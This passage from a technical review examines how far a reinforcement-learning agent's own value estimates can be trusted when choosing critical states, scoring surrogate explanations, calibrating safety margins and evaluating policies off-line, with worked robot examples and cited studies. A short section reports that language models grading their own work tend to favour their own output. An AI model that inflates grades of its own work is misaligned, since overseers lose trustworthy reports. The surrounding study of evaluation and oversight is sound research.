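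*Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a narrower comparison. Its agent plans several actions at once and uses the critic to help decide how many to carry out before planning again. When the measured returns of two sequence lengths differed significantly, the critic ranked them more accurately than chance. But both sequences begin with the same actions, so this does not test how well the critic compares two different actions.

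None of these studies compares an agent's action with the action of a surrogate built to explain the agent. A tester could do this easily in a simulator by replaying both actions many times from each state where the agent and surrogate disagree, then comparing the measured differences in return with the differences the critic estimated. The actions on which they disagree are not a random sample, so the critic's errors on them could be larger or smaller than in the fire-fighting or language-model tests.

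Another approach estimates the difference between two actions' values directly instead of subtracting one estimate from another. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) develops a method for this, drawing on research into medical treatments given in stages. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) proves that its direct estimates approach the truth faster than those of Q-learning as the data grow. With limited data, these estimates may vary more because they rely on importance sampling, which also requires coverage.

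## Choosing important states by the agent's own values

Differences between estimated action values also decide which states people get to see. Nobody can watch an agent in every state it might reach, so many explanations show only the states where the choice of action seems to matter most, or give those states more weight in a score. The usual measure of importance is the gap between the critic's highest and lowest estimates:

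$$I(s) = \max_a \hat{Q}(s,a) - \min_a \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

For an agent that takes its highest-rated action, this is the weight that VIPER gives a state in training.

### From teaching to summaries

According to Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, Clouse introduced the formula to approximate how confident a learner was in a state. Torrey and Taylor used it to measure a state's importance instead. In their experiments, a trained agent can give a learner only a limited number of suggestions, and it saves them for states with a large gap. They reason that if all the actions in a state have the same value, it doesn't matter which one the learner takes. This is correct for true values, but the critic's estimates may be equal only because they are inaccurate.

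*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used the formula to summarize an agent's behaviour for people. Its algorithm runs the agent through 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man, computes the gap at every step and keeps five short clips around states with the largest gaps. In a study, 40 participants watched clips of two agents and chose one to play for them. Their odds of choosing the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with these clips as with random ones. The method remains a standard baseline, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

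Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the agent's highest action-value estimate there exceeds the average estimate by some threshold. For agents without action values, they call a state critical if the agent's choice there is far from random. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the gap between the highest and second-highest estimates. Saulières counts eight works that summarize agents by critical states, and their definitions vary.

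Such summaries can expose a weak agent. Huang and colleagues trained two driving agents that crashed about equally often, the first once per 700 steps and the second once per 640, but the second failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. They showed 60 participants ten critical states per agent, ten random states or a minute of driving. Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse agent. Two of the states that this agent rated as critical plainly were not, which gave viewers a reason to doubt its judgement.

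### A danger the agent does not recognize

Viewers can question only the states that the summary includes. Suppose the delivery robot never encountered ice in training. At a doorway, its critic correctly estimates the value of going through at 10, waiting at 9 and turning back at 4. On an icy ramp, the critic estimates 8 for driving slowly, 8.1 for normal speed and 8 for driving fast, but the true values are 8, 2 and −10.

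| Measure of importance | Doorway | Icy ramp, critic's estimates | Icy ramp, true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest | 6 | 0.1 | 18 |
| Highest minus average | 2.3 | 0.07 | 8 |
| Highest minus second-highest | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |

All three formulas rank the doorway far above the ramp, so a summary with room for one clip shows the doorway. Changing the formula doesn't help, because the error is in the estimates.

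The same error distorts a score. Suppose a surrogate copies the robot at the doorway but drives fast down the ramp, and a tester weights agreement in these two states by the gap between the critic's highest and lowest estimates. The surrogate scores 6 out of 6.1, or 98 percent. If the tester used the gaps between true values instead, it would score 6 out of 24, or 25 percent. Self-estimated value loss is no better, since it puts the loss from driving fast at 0.1 when the true loss is 12.

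Amir and Amir acknowledge that low-quality agents might not recognize states that people consider important, and suggest combining the judgements of several agents. Their participants clearly preferred the HIGHLIGHTS clips to the alternatives only for the best-trained agent. This may be partly because the other agents' values were less accurate, though those agents also had fewer skills to show. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes clips chosen by value gaps as representative of an agent's best performance, and adds other criteria to show the agent's limitations.

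Huang and colleagues rely on the viewer to notice what is missing. In their example, a self-driving car's critical states include a pedestrian on a crosswalk but none crossing elsewhere, so an attentive passenger would be ready to take over when someone crosses outside a crosswalk. They tested this in Pong with hand-picked sets of states. Leaving out one important state did not significantly lower participants' stated trust in the agent. Participants seemed slightly more willing to take control, but the evidence was weak, and each condition had only about 12 people. Showing the agent making a wrong move did lower trust, but a summary can do that only if it includes the state where the agent makes that move.

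An agent's value estimates can also be correctly similar for every action in a dangerous state. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, point out that when a collision is unavoidable, every action has a similarly low value. The formula then gives the state little importance, although an engineer looking for failures would want to see it. It gives high importance to a state in which a car is driving safely in a gap between other cars, because most other actions would cause a crash.

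They tested this in a simulation where a program controlled the traffic around a self-driving car and tried to make it crash. Rewarding the program for states with large value gaps produced only slightly more unsafe driving than a simple rule based on distance. A classifier trained on people's judgements of danger did better, raising the median share of unsafe moments from 21 to 32 percent in one of two starting situations.

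### Checking importance against results

*Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) ranked whole episodes by their average value gap. The episodes came from throughout an agent's training on LunarLander, so they included both good and bad landings. The five top-ranked episodes all ran to the limit of 1,000 steps and earned 117 points on average. The team then took the top-ranked episode, forced a different action at each step in turn and let the agent continue. Some of these changes led to higher rewards.

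This is a somewhat unfair test of the formula, which was designed to find important states rather than good episodes. Clifford and colleagues raised the average reward of the top five to 207 points by multiplying each gap by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal. But that measure also comes from the agent's value function, so it could be wrong in the same states.

In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to copy demonstrations, giving more weight to states judged more important. When Huang and colleagues' value gap set the weights, the robots succeeded in 46.0 percent of attempts on average over four tasks, compared with 48.5 percent when all states counted equally. Using the gap raised the success rate in two tasks and lowered it in the other two. In a hammering task, the gap missed the moment when the gripper lines up with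 the handle, where a small error makes the robot drop the hammer.

The team's own measure raised average success to 61.5 percent. They compute it by training an adversary that adds small disturbances to the robot's actions and a new critic that learns which disturbances lead to failure. A state is important if a small disturbance there makes failure much more likely. This score is still a critic's estimate, but the critic has learned from runs that contain the kind of mistake it evaluates.

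*CARL* (2025) measures importance without a critic, by resampling the agent's action in a state and recording how much the final reward varies. In over half of the states, the choice of action barely affected the reward. The important states were those where the agent's choice was more random, which is the reverse of Huang and colleagues' rule for agents without action values. The method may partly explain this, because if an agent nearly always takes the same action in a state, resampling rarely changes the action, and the state looks unimportant even if another action would be disastrous.

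### True and proxy criticality

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, made the most careful comparison between an agent's own signal and measured losses. They define *true criticality* as the average reward lost when random actions replace the agent's for $n$ steps, after which the agent takes over again:

$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

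Here $R$ is the discounted reward from time $t$ onwards, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the same policy with random actions at steps $t$ to $t+n-1$. When $n = 1$, following $\pi'(t,n)$ resembles a single-deviation rollout, except that the deviating action is random instead of the surrogate's.

The team uses random actions because the action the agent rates worst may be harmless. Their earlier paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describes a policy as "potentially unaware of its own failings".

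True criticality still depends on how well the agent acts. On the icy ramp, the robot drives at normal speed, which has a true value of 2. A random action is worth 0 on average, so true criticality is 2. If the robot drove slowly, true criticality would be 8. If it drove fast, true criticality would be −10, because a random action would be better on average. The measure can therefore be low when the agent is making a serious mistake. Grushin and colleagues considered comparing random actions with the best possible policy instead, but finding that policy is usually too hard.

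They call the agent's own signal *proxy criticality*. They trained two agents for Pong and two for Beamrider, a game in which the player shoots enemy ships. In each game, one agent used APE-X, a version of DQN, and its signal was the gap between its highest and lowest action values. The other used A3C, an actor-critic method, and its signal was the gap between the log probabilities of its most and least likely actions. Therefore, only the APE-X results test the value formula directly.

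The relationship between the signal and true criticality was weak and noisy. In Beamrider, many moments with a high A3C signal had a true criticality near zero for small $n$. In Pong, the A3C agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, yet its signal appeared to underestimate the criticality of moments in the middle of the signal's range.

### Calibrating the signal

Grushin and colleagues argue that even a weak signal is useful if measurements show how much loss usually goes with each of its values. They turn the signal into a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent can probably tolerate before it loses more than a chosen amount. The calibration has five steps:

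1. Run the agent for 1,000 episodes and pick one moment from each. Half the moments are random. The others are spread across the range of the signal, because high values are rare.
2. At each moment, measure true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. Each measurement takes at least ten runs, and more if needed to bring the margin of error down to 0.2.
3. Discard the 5 percent of moments with the highest signals, where data are sparse. Smooth the rest to estimate the distribution of losses at each signal value.
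4. For each signal value and number of random actions, find the loss that 95 percent of cases do not exceed. Raise this limit where necessary so that it never falls as the signal rises.
5. Choose a tolerable loss. The safety margin is the largest tested number of random actions for which the limit, and the limits for all smaller numbers, stay within it.

For example, suppose that at some signal value the limits for 1, 2, 4 and 8 random actions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. The safety margin is 2 if the user can tolerate a loss of 0.5, and 4 if the user can tolerate a loss of 1.

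The measurements for both agents in both games took about a week on one computer. After that, a user can look up the margin from the agent's current signal alone. The team also repeated the calibration on part of the data and tested the limits on 200 moments it had set aside. The limits held in 93 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions. The target was 95 percent.

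Calibration can't add information that the signal lacks. If the signal had no relation to the losses, every moment would get the same margin, which would be valid on average but useless for telling moments apart. A signal that often misses danger also makes the margins too small, so safe moments look risky.

The 95 percent limit can still miss rare dangers. Suppose 3 percent of the moments with a low signal are icy ramps and the rest are harmless. The limit can then be close to zero, because all the ramps fall within the 5 percent of moments that are allowed to exceed it. A 99 percent limit would reflect the ramps but needs more data. By the team's rough, conservative estimate, each limit is based on only about 35 to 50 moments.

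### What the signal caught before a loss

Grushin and colleagues tested whether the margins predict real failures by recording the margins before the agent's ship was destroyed in 100 episodes of Beamrider.

| Agent | Tolerable loss | Average margin, all moments | Four steps before destruction | One step before destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.72 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
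| A3C | 0.5 | 3.09 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 9.20 | 3.42 | 2.48 |

For the A3C agent, 47 percent of these losses came just after a moment when the safety margin was in its lowest 5 percent. If the signal were unrelated to the losses, the share would be about 5 percent. For the APE-X agent, whose signal is the value gap, the share was 22 percent. The team concludes that supervising 5 percent of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses.

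This is good evidence that an agent's own signal is informative, but the figures don't show that calibration improved it. The team counted how often the signal was in its top 5 percent. Calibration never gives a moment with a higher signal a larger margin, so it can't move a moment up the ranking. It helps by translating the signal into a number of mistakes and an amount of reward, which people can interpret.

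The team also did not test whether a supervisor could prevent the losses. One step is very little warning, and the APE-X agent's margins were still about average four steps before destruction. The A3C agent's margins had already fallen well below average by then, so its signal would be more useful.

The signal rose before many losses. Grushin and colleagues suggest that the agent had met similar situations in training and learned that the choice mattered there, but chose wrongly this time. True criticality could be low at such a moment because random actions might do no worse than the agent's, so the agent's signal can be the better warning. The robot on the ramp, by contrast, has not learned that its speed matters there, so its signal stays low.

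A tester could calibrate self-estimated value loss in the same way, using the surrogate's actions instead of random ones. The sample would have to include disagreements that the critic rates as harmless, because checking only the largest estimated losses would miss the ramp.

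## When a second estimate is independent of the agent

A tester who distrusts an agent's critic can train a second critic and compare the two. How much their agreement proves depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each critic is typically wrong by 3 points, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. The typical gap between their estimates is then:

$$3\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

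If the two critics' errors are unrelated, their estimates typically differ by 4.2 points, which is enough to warn the tester. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the estimates typically differ by only 1.3 points, so they seem to confirm each other even though both are still wrong by about 3 points. Critics can share errors because they have the same training data, network design, training targets or reward function.

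### Where shared errors come from

Suppose going right at the delivery robot's junction earns 18 or nothing with equal probability, so its true value is 9. In a log of ten episodes, the robot goes right twice and earns 18 both times. Any critic that fits this log closely will value going right at 18, so a second critic trained on the same log will give the same estimate. New episodes would reveal the error, because about half of the trips to the right would earn nothing.

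Reusing the critic's training data also weakens doubly robust estimators, which use a critic's errors on logged actions to correct its estimates. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) explains that, in a similar estimator of treatment effects, a model's errors on its own training data may be too small to provide the correction. Here, the critic's error is zero on both trips to the right, so the estimate for a surrogate that always goes right stays at 18. If a new log of ten episodes contains two trips to the right that earned 18 and 0, the correction is 5 × (0 − 18) / 10 = −9, and the estimate falls to 9.

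*Cross-fitting* gives this protection without permanently setting data aside. The tester divides the episodes into, say, five groups, trains a critic on four of them and corrects it with the fifth. The tester repeats this until each group has served once as the correction, then averages the results. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) contains a short proof that this works. Once the training groups are fixed, so is the critic, and chance errors in the held-out group average out to zero. Their variance shrinks as the critic improves and as the held-out group grows.

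*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) cross-fits both a critic and the ratios of how often the evaluated policy reaches each situation to how often that situation appears in the log. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors. If each error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, 10,000 episodes reduce each to a tenth of its original size and their product to a hundredth. The estimate also approaches the true value if only the critic or only the ratios become accurate.

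The groups should consist of whole episodes. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) points out that separate episodes are independent, but parts of one long episode are not, however it is divided. Neighbouring steps of a robot's drive are nearly identical, so splitting the steps at random would put almost the same data in each group. The tester should also leave out the episodes used to train the surrogate, and those used to train the agent if it learned from a log.

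Held-out episodes don't help with actions that no episode contains. A critic's design determines how it estimates the values of those actions, so a second critic of the same design will estimate them in the same way. For example, the straight line fitted at the junction will give waiting a value of 7.5 on every new log, although waiting is worth 0. Neural networks can have similar built-in biases. Moghaddasi's critics ranked the actions alike for every type of agent even before training.

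Importance sampling, an estimator from another family, avoids this problem because it doesn't use a value network. It can't estimate the value of waiting either, but its effective sample size of zero shows that the 7.5 came from the straight line and not from the log.

Two critics can also share errors because of their training targets. If both learn from their own highest estimate for the next state, both will tend to overestimate, even if their data and designs differ. Fitted Q evaluation avoids this by using the estimate for a fixed policy's action instead, which is probably why Paine and colleagues' refitted critics overestimated less. But it still learns from its own estimates of later states, so errors in those estimates spread to earlier states. Using returns from complete episodes avoids this too, but adds noise.

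The reward function is the hardest link to break. Let $r_t$ be the recorded reward and $r_t^*$ the reward the designers should have chosen. Then:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t r_t = \mathbb{E}\sum_t r_t^* + \mathbb{E}\sum_t \left(r_t - r_t^*\right)$$

The realized return includes the last term, and so does every accurate estimator of the recorded return. So no estimator that uses the same reward can reveal that the reward is wrong, and more data only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. To find that out, the tester has to measure some other outcome. For example, *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a policy for giving hospital patients potassium. The reward is 1 if the patient's potassium level is in the normal range within two hours of a dose. Even a perfect estimate of this return would not show whether the patients recovered sooner.

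### Choosing the evaluator

Fitted Q evaluation has its own settings, such as the network's size and the learning rate. In ordinary prediction, a tester would keep the settings that gave the most accurate predictions on held-out data, but here the log contains no correct answers to compare against, because nobody has measured the surrogate's true values. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) calls this a "chicken-and-egg situation" because tuning an agent without running it requires an evaluator, which also has to be tuned.

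The critic's one-step error may seem like a good substitute. It is the gap between the critic's estimate for the current state and the reward plus its estimate for the next state. Suppose the delivery robot leaves the depot and is equally likely to find the lift working or broken. It earns 10 if the lift works and nothing otherwise, without discounting.

| Critic | Depot | Lift working | Lift broken | Squared one-step errors per trip |
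|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Wrong | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The wrong critic gets the better score because squaring the errors penalizes the correct one for the lift's unpredictability. The correct critic's estimate at the depot is the average, 5, but the next value is always 5 away from that, so the critic loses 25 points there on every trip.

Zhang and Jiang solve this with a tournament between candidate critics, based on an earlier theoretical method. For each pair of critics, they group the logged steps so that each critic gives roughly the same value to every step in a group. Within each group, they average the reward plus the tested critic's estimate for the next step, and measure how far the critic's values are from these averages. A critic's score is its largest error in any pairing, and the critic with the lowest score wins. In the lift example, averaging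 at the depot turns the tens and zeros into 5, so the correct critic has no error left. The wrong critic is still off by 2.5 in both later states. If each group holds only one step, the noise returns, so the method tries several group sizes and keeps the size that gives the lowest score.

In five Atari games, the tournament, using roughly a twentieth of the data (50,000 logged steps against a million), chose between policies about as well as fitted Q evaluation. Zhang and Jiang also tried ranking agents by their own average value estimates. These rankings did as well as the tournament in Pong, LunarLander and a pendulum task, but failed badly in Seaquest and in Acrobot, a task with a two-jointed arm. An agent's own estimates can be a good guide in one task and useless in another, and we can't tell which from the estimates alone.

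For simulated robots with continuous actions, no version of the tournament consistently beat a random ranking, because the agents' critics were too inaccurate. The team then replaced those critics with new ones, trained by fitted Q evaluation with several settings, and used a version of the tournament to choose among them for each policy. In all three tasks, the resulting value estimates were more accurate than those from the best single setting. This version suits surrogates because it needs only a policy and some candidate critics for that policy.

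Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, propose a simpler contest, which needs no groups. Let $\delta_i$ be critic $i$'s one-step error, $h_{ij}$ the difference between the values that critics $i$ and $j$ give to a logged action, and $h'_{ij}$ the same difference at the next step. Critic $i$'s score against critic $j$, with bars for averages over held-out steps, is:

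$$\left|\overline{h_{ij}\,\delta_i}\right| - \tfrac{1}{4}\left|\overline{h_{ij}\left(h_{ij} - \gamma h'_{ij}\right)}\right|$$

The one-step errors are not squared, so positive and negative errors due to chance cancel. If critic $j$ is correct, $h_{ij}$ equals critic $i$'s error, and the first term is large wherever critic $i$ is wrong. The second term limits how much comparison with a very bad critic can worsen a good critic's score. The method again takes each critic's worst score and selects the critic whose worst score is lowest. In the lift example, the correct critic scores 0 and the wrong one scores 2.3.

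The team compared this method with an earlier tournament and with squared one-step error. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and DeepOPE is a set of policies for simulated robots. The table shows the average error in the estimated return, which for DeepOPE is given as a share of the range between the worst and best policies' returns.

| Selection method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
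|---|---|---|---|
| New tournament | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| Earlier tournament, unnormalized | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.59 |
| Squared one-step error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.73 |

Both tournaments are clearly better than squared one-step error. But poor coverage roughly triples the new method's error, and on DeepOPE every method is off by more than half the range. An error that large need not make a ranking wrong if it is similar for all policies, but it makes a single estimate nearly useless.

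A tournament can only pick from its candidates, so if they all share an error, the winner has it too. Van der Laan and colleagues prove guarantees only relative to the best candidate. DeepOPE's 60 candidates per case were all neural networks trained by fitted Q evaluation, so they may have shared errors. A tester could also enter the agent's own critic in a tournament against critics refitted to the agent's policy. A clear loss would be evidence against the agent's critic, but a win would be little evidence that its estimates are accurate for actions missing from the log.

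### Intervals that are too narrow

A confidence interval usually reflects chance variation in the data, so it can be narrow even when the estimate is badly biased. Mandyam and colleagues tested this in four settings: inventory control, a sepsis simulator, the half-cheetah robot and the potassium records. One of their comparison methods fits a critic and calculates an interval by bootstrapping. Bootstrapping measures how much an estimate varies when the data are resampled, so it can't reveal an error that every resampled fit shares. For one starting state of the half-cheetah, the interval was 1,820 to 1,880, but the true value was 1,990. According to the printed figures, the bootstrapped intervals missed the true value in all four settings, although the paper counts one of them as containing it.

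Their own method also uses a learned model, but checks it against separate data. It trains a model of the environment on half the log and runs the evaluated policy inside that model. It then corrects the result using reweighted real episodes from the other half. Finally, it repeats the process with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates.

| Method | 95 percent interval for the half-cheetah policy (true value 1,976) |
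|---|---|
| Importance sampling, real episodes only | 1,814 to 2,096 |
| Importance sampling, generated episodes added | 970 to 1,122 |
| Cross-fitted correction | 1,821 to 2,103 |

Adding generated episodes without a correction produced a narrow interval far from the true value. The correction fixed this, but the corrected interval was no narrower than one from real episodes alone. In repeated tests across the four settings, the corrected intervals contained the true value 96 to 98 percent of the time.

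Those rates depend on correct logging probabilities. In the inventory task, the logging policy chose each of 11 actions with equal probability, about 9 percent. When the team set five of these probabilities one percentage point too high and five others one point too low, the intervals contained the true value 90 percent of the time. With three-point errors, they contained it 72 percent of the time.

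### Asking experts about influential data

People may know things about a dataset that no estimator can learn from it. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) look for the logged steps that most affect an estimate and show them to an expert. They measure a step's influence as the change in the estimate when the step is removed, as a share of the estimate. For some kinds of fitted Q evaluation, they found formulas that give this influence exactly without refitting the critic for every step.

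The estimate passes this check if no step has an influence above 5 percent. Otherwise, an expert judges whether the influential steps are typical. No expert is needed if an influential step leads to a situation where the log has no similar example of the action the evaluated policy would take next, because the log then can't support an estimate.

The team tried this on records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Of 6,863 logged steps, six had an influence above the threshold. In one, which alone changed the estimate by 29 percent, a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply but nobody gave treatment. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was alert and otherwise stable, and concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, harmless dip. In another, treatment seemed to come one step too late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After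 the team corrected the data, neither step was influential.

This check brings in knowledge from outside the log, but it only finds errors concentrated in a few steps. It can miss a reward that is wrong in every episode, because no single step may stand out. Influence also depends on the estimator. In the original junction log, where both trips to the right earned 9, removing one lowers the ordinary importance sampling estimate from 9 to 5, an influence of 44 percent. The weighted estimate stays at 9, although it then depends on a single trip. The tester should also hide from the expert whether a step raises or lowers the estimate, so that the expert's hopes for the result don't affect the judgement.

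### Policies that the log can evaluate

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) instead build policies that can be evaluated using existing records. They fit decision trees to doctors' recorded treatments, so that each leaf groups patients whom doctors tend to treat alike. The policy then recommends the most common treatment in the patient's leaf, or lets the doctor choose among the two or three most common.

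They compared these policies with others learned by reinforcement learning, using weighted importance sampling and 50 random splits of the data. The table shows averages for sepsis, where the reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death.

| Policy | Estimated return | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 628.9 |
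| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest estimate, which would mean that almost everyone survives. This estimate is unreliable because its effective sample size is too small. Without the last column, which gives that size, random treatment would appear to be the best option.

The estimates for the tree-based policies are more credible, but they don't prove an improvement. For the single most common treatment, the middle half of the 50 estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9, a range that includes the doctors' result. The results also assume that the records contain everything that affected both treatment and outcome.

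The approach suits surrogates, because a surrogate that explains an agent should stay close to the agent's logged behaviour anyway. But a high effective sample size can come mostly from states where the surrogate and the agent agree, and those states don't show what happens when the two differ.

### Language models that grade themselves

A language model's grade of its own work is not independent, because the same network, trained on the same data and often for the same goal, produced both. Language models also tend to favour their own output when they judge finished work. A value model trained alongside the agent is not independent either. *VinePPO* compared a critic's estimates with measured outcomes and found serious errors. Another copy of the same model with a different prompt is also not independent. Running the work's tests, replaying the task or asking a person to grade it provides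 evidence from outside the model.

### A report for one surrogate

The robot vacuum always cleans while any room is left to clean, and its surrogate charges first when the battery is low. To compare them, a tester runs the vacuum for 1,000 new episodes. The battery runs low in 200 of them, and at that point the tester makes the vacuum charge one time in ten. Suppose the log comes out exactly as expected. In 800 episodes the battery never runs low and the return is 1. In 180 the vacuum cleans on a low battery, with an average return of −0.35, and in 20 it charges first, with a return of 0.9. The tester then runs both policies 1,000 times from the same starting states.

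| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement in the vacuum's usual states | 97% |
| Agreement in the surrogate's own states | 99% |
| Agreement of the rule "always clean" | 100% |
| Self-estimated value loss per episode | 0.02 |
| Surrogate's return by weighted importance sampling | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Vacuum's return by the same method | 0.73 ± 0.07 |
| Effective sample size for the surrogate | 357 of 1,000 |
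| Logged episodes with the surrogate's differing action | 20 |
| Realized return, surrogate minus vacuum | 0.25 ± 0.07 |

The critic's estimate shows a small loss, but two measurements that don't use the critic show a gain of about 0.25. The surrogate avoids a mistake that the vacuum makes, so it would be a good replacement for the vacuum but is a misleading explanation of it. "Always clean" describes the vacuum better.

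The count of 20 episodes matters because the effective sample size of 357 comes largely from episodes where the two policies agree. All 20 charging episodes ended well, which explains the surrogate's narrow interval. But 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent, so the realized returns are the better evidence here.

Other surrogates will produce other patterns.

| Pattern | Likely reading |
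|---|---|
| High agreement in the agent's states, low agreement in the surrogate's | The surrogate drifts into unfamiliar states. It may still predict the agent's usual actions but is a risky replacement. |
| Low agreement, little loss by any measure | Many actions are interchangeable. The surrogate can replace the agent but predicts its next action poorly. |
| Small self-estimated loss, large measured loss | The critic misses a danger, or its training did not cover the states the surrogate reaches. Replaying both actions from the states where they differ will show where. |
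| Large self-estimated loss, no measured loss | The critic reports a difference that doesn't affect the return. It may still show what the agent prefers. |
| Independent estimate far from the realized return | The log lacks coverage, the logging probabilities are wrong, or the test runs took place in a different environment from the log. |
| Good return, bad result on a separately measured outcome | The reward leaves out something that matters. |

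When nobody can run the surrogate and the log contains few or none of the actions where it differs from the agent, the report should state how many of those actions the log contains and leave the surrogate's return blank. A doubly robust estimate that uses the agent's critic would only repeat the agent's own value estimates in the states where the tester needs independent ones.
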